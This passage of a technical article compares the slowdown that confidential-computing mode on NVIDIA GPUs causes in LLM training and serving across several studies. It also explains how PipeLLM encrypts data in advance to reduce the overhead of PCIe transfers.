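Encryption slows training more, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data throughout. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's models on eight B200s. Confidential mode added 13% to the training time for a dense model with 41 billion weights, and 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. They summarise the training slowdown as 10 to 13%, but this range excludes their test of the dense model with 8-bit numbers, where the time rose by 24%. Calculations in 8 bits are faster, so the GPUs spent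 a larger share of their time on encrypted traffic.

### Why studies of older GPUs disagree

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger slowdowns on a single H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100. With Llama 3.1 8B, confidential mode reduced throughput by 62.8% when handling one request at a time and by 35.0% when handling 64. The paper's additions to the confidential VM, which protect applications from the VM's administrators, had no measurable effect on speed.

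The true loss may be smaller than those percentages suggest. Schambach and colleagues also found that the time between tokens rose by 73.9% at worst and 35.2% at best, which should reduce throughput by 43% and 26%. The throughput figures make more sense if they measure how much faster the ordinary GPU was than the confidential one, in which case the actual losses would be about 39% at worst and 26% at best.

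Either way, the loss is far above the 1 to 4% loss on a well-configured B200. The test conditions explain much of the difference. The model was small and used 8-bit weights, so each step was short and any fixed delay took up a large share of it. Prompts and answers were only 128 tokens long, and the serving software, NVIDIA's Triton with TensorRT-LLM, dated from early 2025. Asad and Grunseid measured a similar loss on the newer B200 with a model of the same size and unpatched SGLang, which suggests that software matters more here than GPU generation. This remains an inference because nobody appears to have rerun the H200 test with current software.

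The baseline is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets of figures. Schambach and colleagues and the B200 study both compared a confidential VM with an ordinary VM, so both sets include the slowdown from protecting the host's memory.

Two studies of the H100 found smaller losses with models of about the same size. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4 to 8%, which shrank with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests. Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in vLLM and found losses ranging from none to about 14%. Both studies used earlier software, with 16-bit weights in at least some of the tests, which may partly explain the smaller losses. Encryption can reduce speed by a smaller percentage when the software is slower, because the GPU already spends time waiting.

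Faster GPUs could also increase the relative loss, because they finish their calculations sooner while trips to the host take as long as before. For the same workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The comparison is not exact, because the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. But they also checked an H200, whose encrypted link was about as slow as the B300's, and there confidential mode cancelled the benefit of vLLM's overlap without making the overlap harmful.

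### Encrypting data before the GPU asks for it

None of these fixes helps much if the model doesn't fit on the GPU. *PipeLLM* gives the example of running OPT-66B, a 132 GB model, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. The serving software, FlexGen, keeps some layers in host memory and loads them onto the GPU when they're needed, so at least 52 GB has to cross the bus on every pass through the model. This takes 0.8 seconds at the unencrypted rate of 64 GB/s, but almost 9 seconds at the confidential link's 6 GB/s. With encryption, throughput fell by as much as 88.2%.

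Conversations can cause the same problem even if the model fits in GPU memory. With OPT-30B in vLLM, the GPU ran short of space for the KV cache and had to swap parts of it to the host and back. Confidential mode then reduced performance by 33 to 53%. At low request rates, when there was little swapping, the slowdown almost disappeared.

The PipeLLM software reduces these losses by guessing which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it in advance. The guesses are usually easy. FlexGen loads layers in the same order on every pass, so layer 4 follows layer 3. When vLLM runs short of memory, it sets conversations aside one by one, and it normally starts by bringing back the one it set aside last.

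Encrypting data in advance is difficult because the IV depends on the message count, so data encrypted as message 8 works only if it is the eighth message sent. Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted a layer as message 8, but the layer is needed on the GPU when the next message is number 6. PipeLLM sends two one-byte dummy messages as numbers 6 and 7, then sends the layer. If the count has already reached 9, the host has to encrypt the layer again. PipeLLM therefore guesses a slightly high number to leave room for small messages such as tokens.

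PipeLLM must also avoid sending outdated data, so after encrypting a block in advance, it makes the original memory read-only. If the application tries to change that memory, the processor raises a fault and PipeLLM discards the ciphertext. Prepared ciphertext stays in the VM's private memory until the guess proves correct, so the host never sees data encrypted under a number that PipeLLM might reuse for other data.

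PipeLLM's method reduced the loss to less than 19.6% when layers had to move, and to between 5% and 14% when OPT-30B's cache had to move. PipeLLM also encrypts on several processor threads when it moves layers. Most of the remaining loss comes from the link, which reached only about 40 GB/s in confidential mode even when the data was already encrypted.

When the software predicted the order wrongly every time in a test, performance was only 8.3% lower than with correct predictions. The software could still use much of the ciphertext it had prepared, and it spent most of the extra time on dummy messages. The test covered only one model and one set of requests, so a system with no regular pattern at all might do worse.

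The host can also see the dummy messages and tell from them when the server is swapping data and how often the software guesses wrong. This could reveal how the application uses its memory. The PipeLLM paper leaves open whether an attacker could exploit this.

Encrypting the weights once and sending the same ciphertext each time would avoid encrypting them again for every transfer. But the GPU would have to accept repeated messages, and an attacker could then replay old ones or recognise when the same data is sent again. *PipeLLM* suggests that future GPUs could support ciphertext reuse safely with dedicated hardware.

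### What PCIe encryption in hardware might save

IDE and TDISP should remove much of the overhead of PCIe transfers, because the driver no longer has to encrypt the data. No published study appears to have measured either on an AI accelerator. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to help, as do Yin and Wang, but both pairs tested systems without it.

IDE's prefix and tag add only 16 bytes to each packet, or about 3% if the packet carries 512 bytes of payload. If the hardware encrypted at full speed, the 70 GB model would load in little more than the 1.4 seconds it takes without encryption.

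It is less certain whether the hardware can keep up on a busy server. *PipeLLM* points out that a standard H100 server has two processors and eight GPUs. Four GPUs per processor, each with a 64 GB/s link, would need 256 GB/s of encryption in each direction. The effect on command submissions is harder to estimate. With access to the VM's private memory, a GPU could in principle fetch unencrypted commands, but the 12-microsecond delay would shrink only if NVIDIA changed its driver and firmware to allow this. TDISP also wouldn't reduce the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, which already uses hardware.
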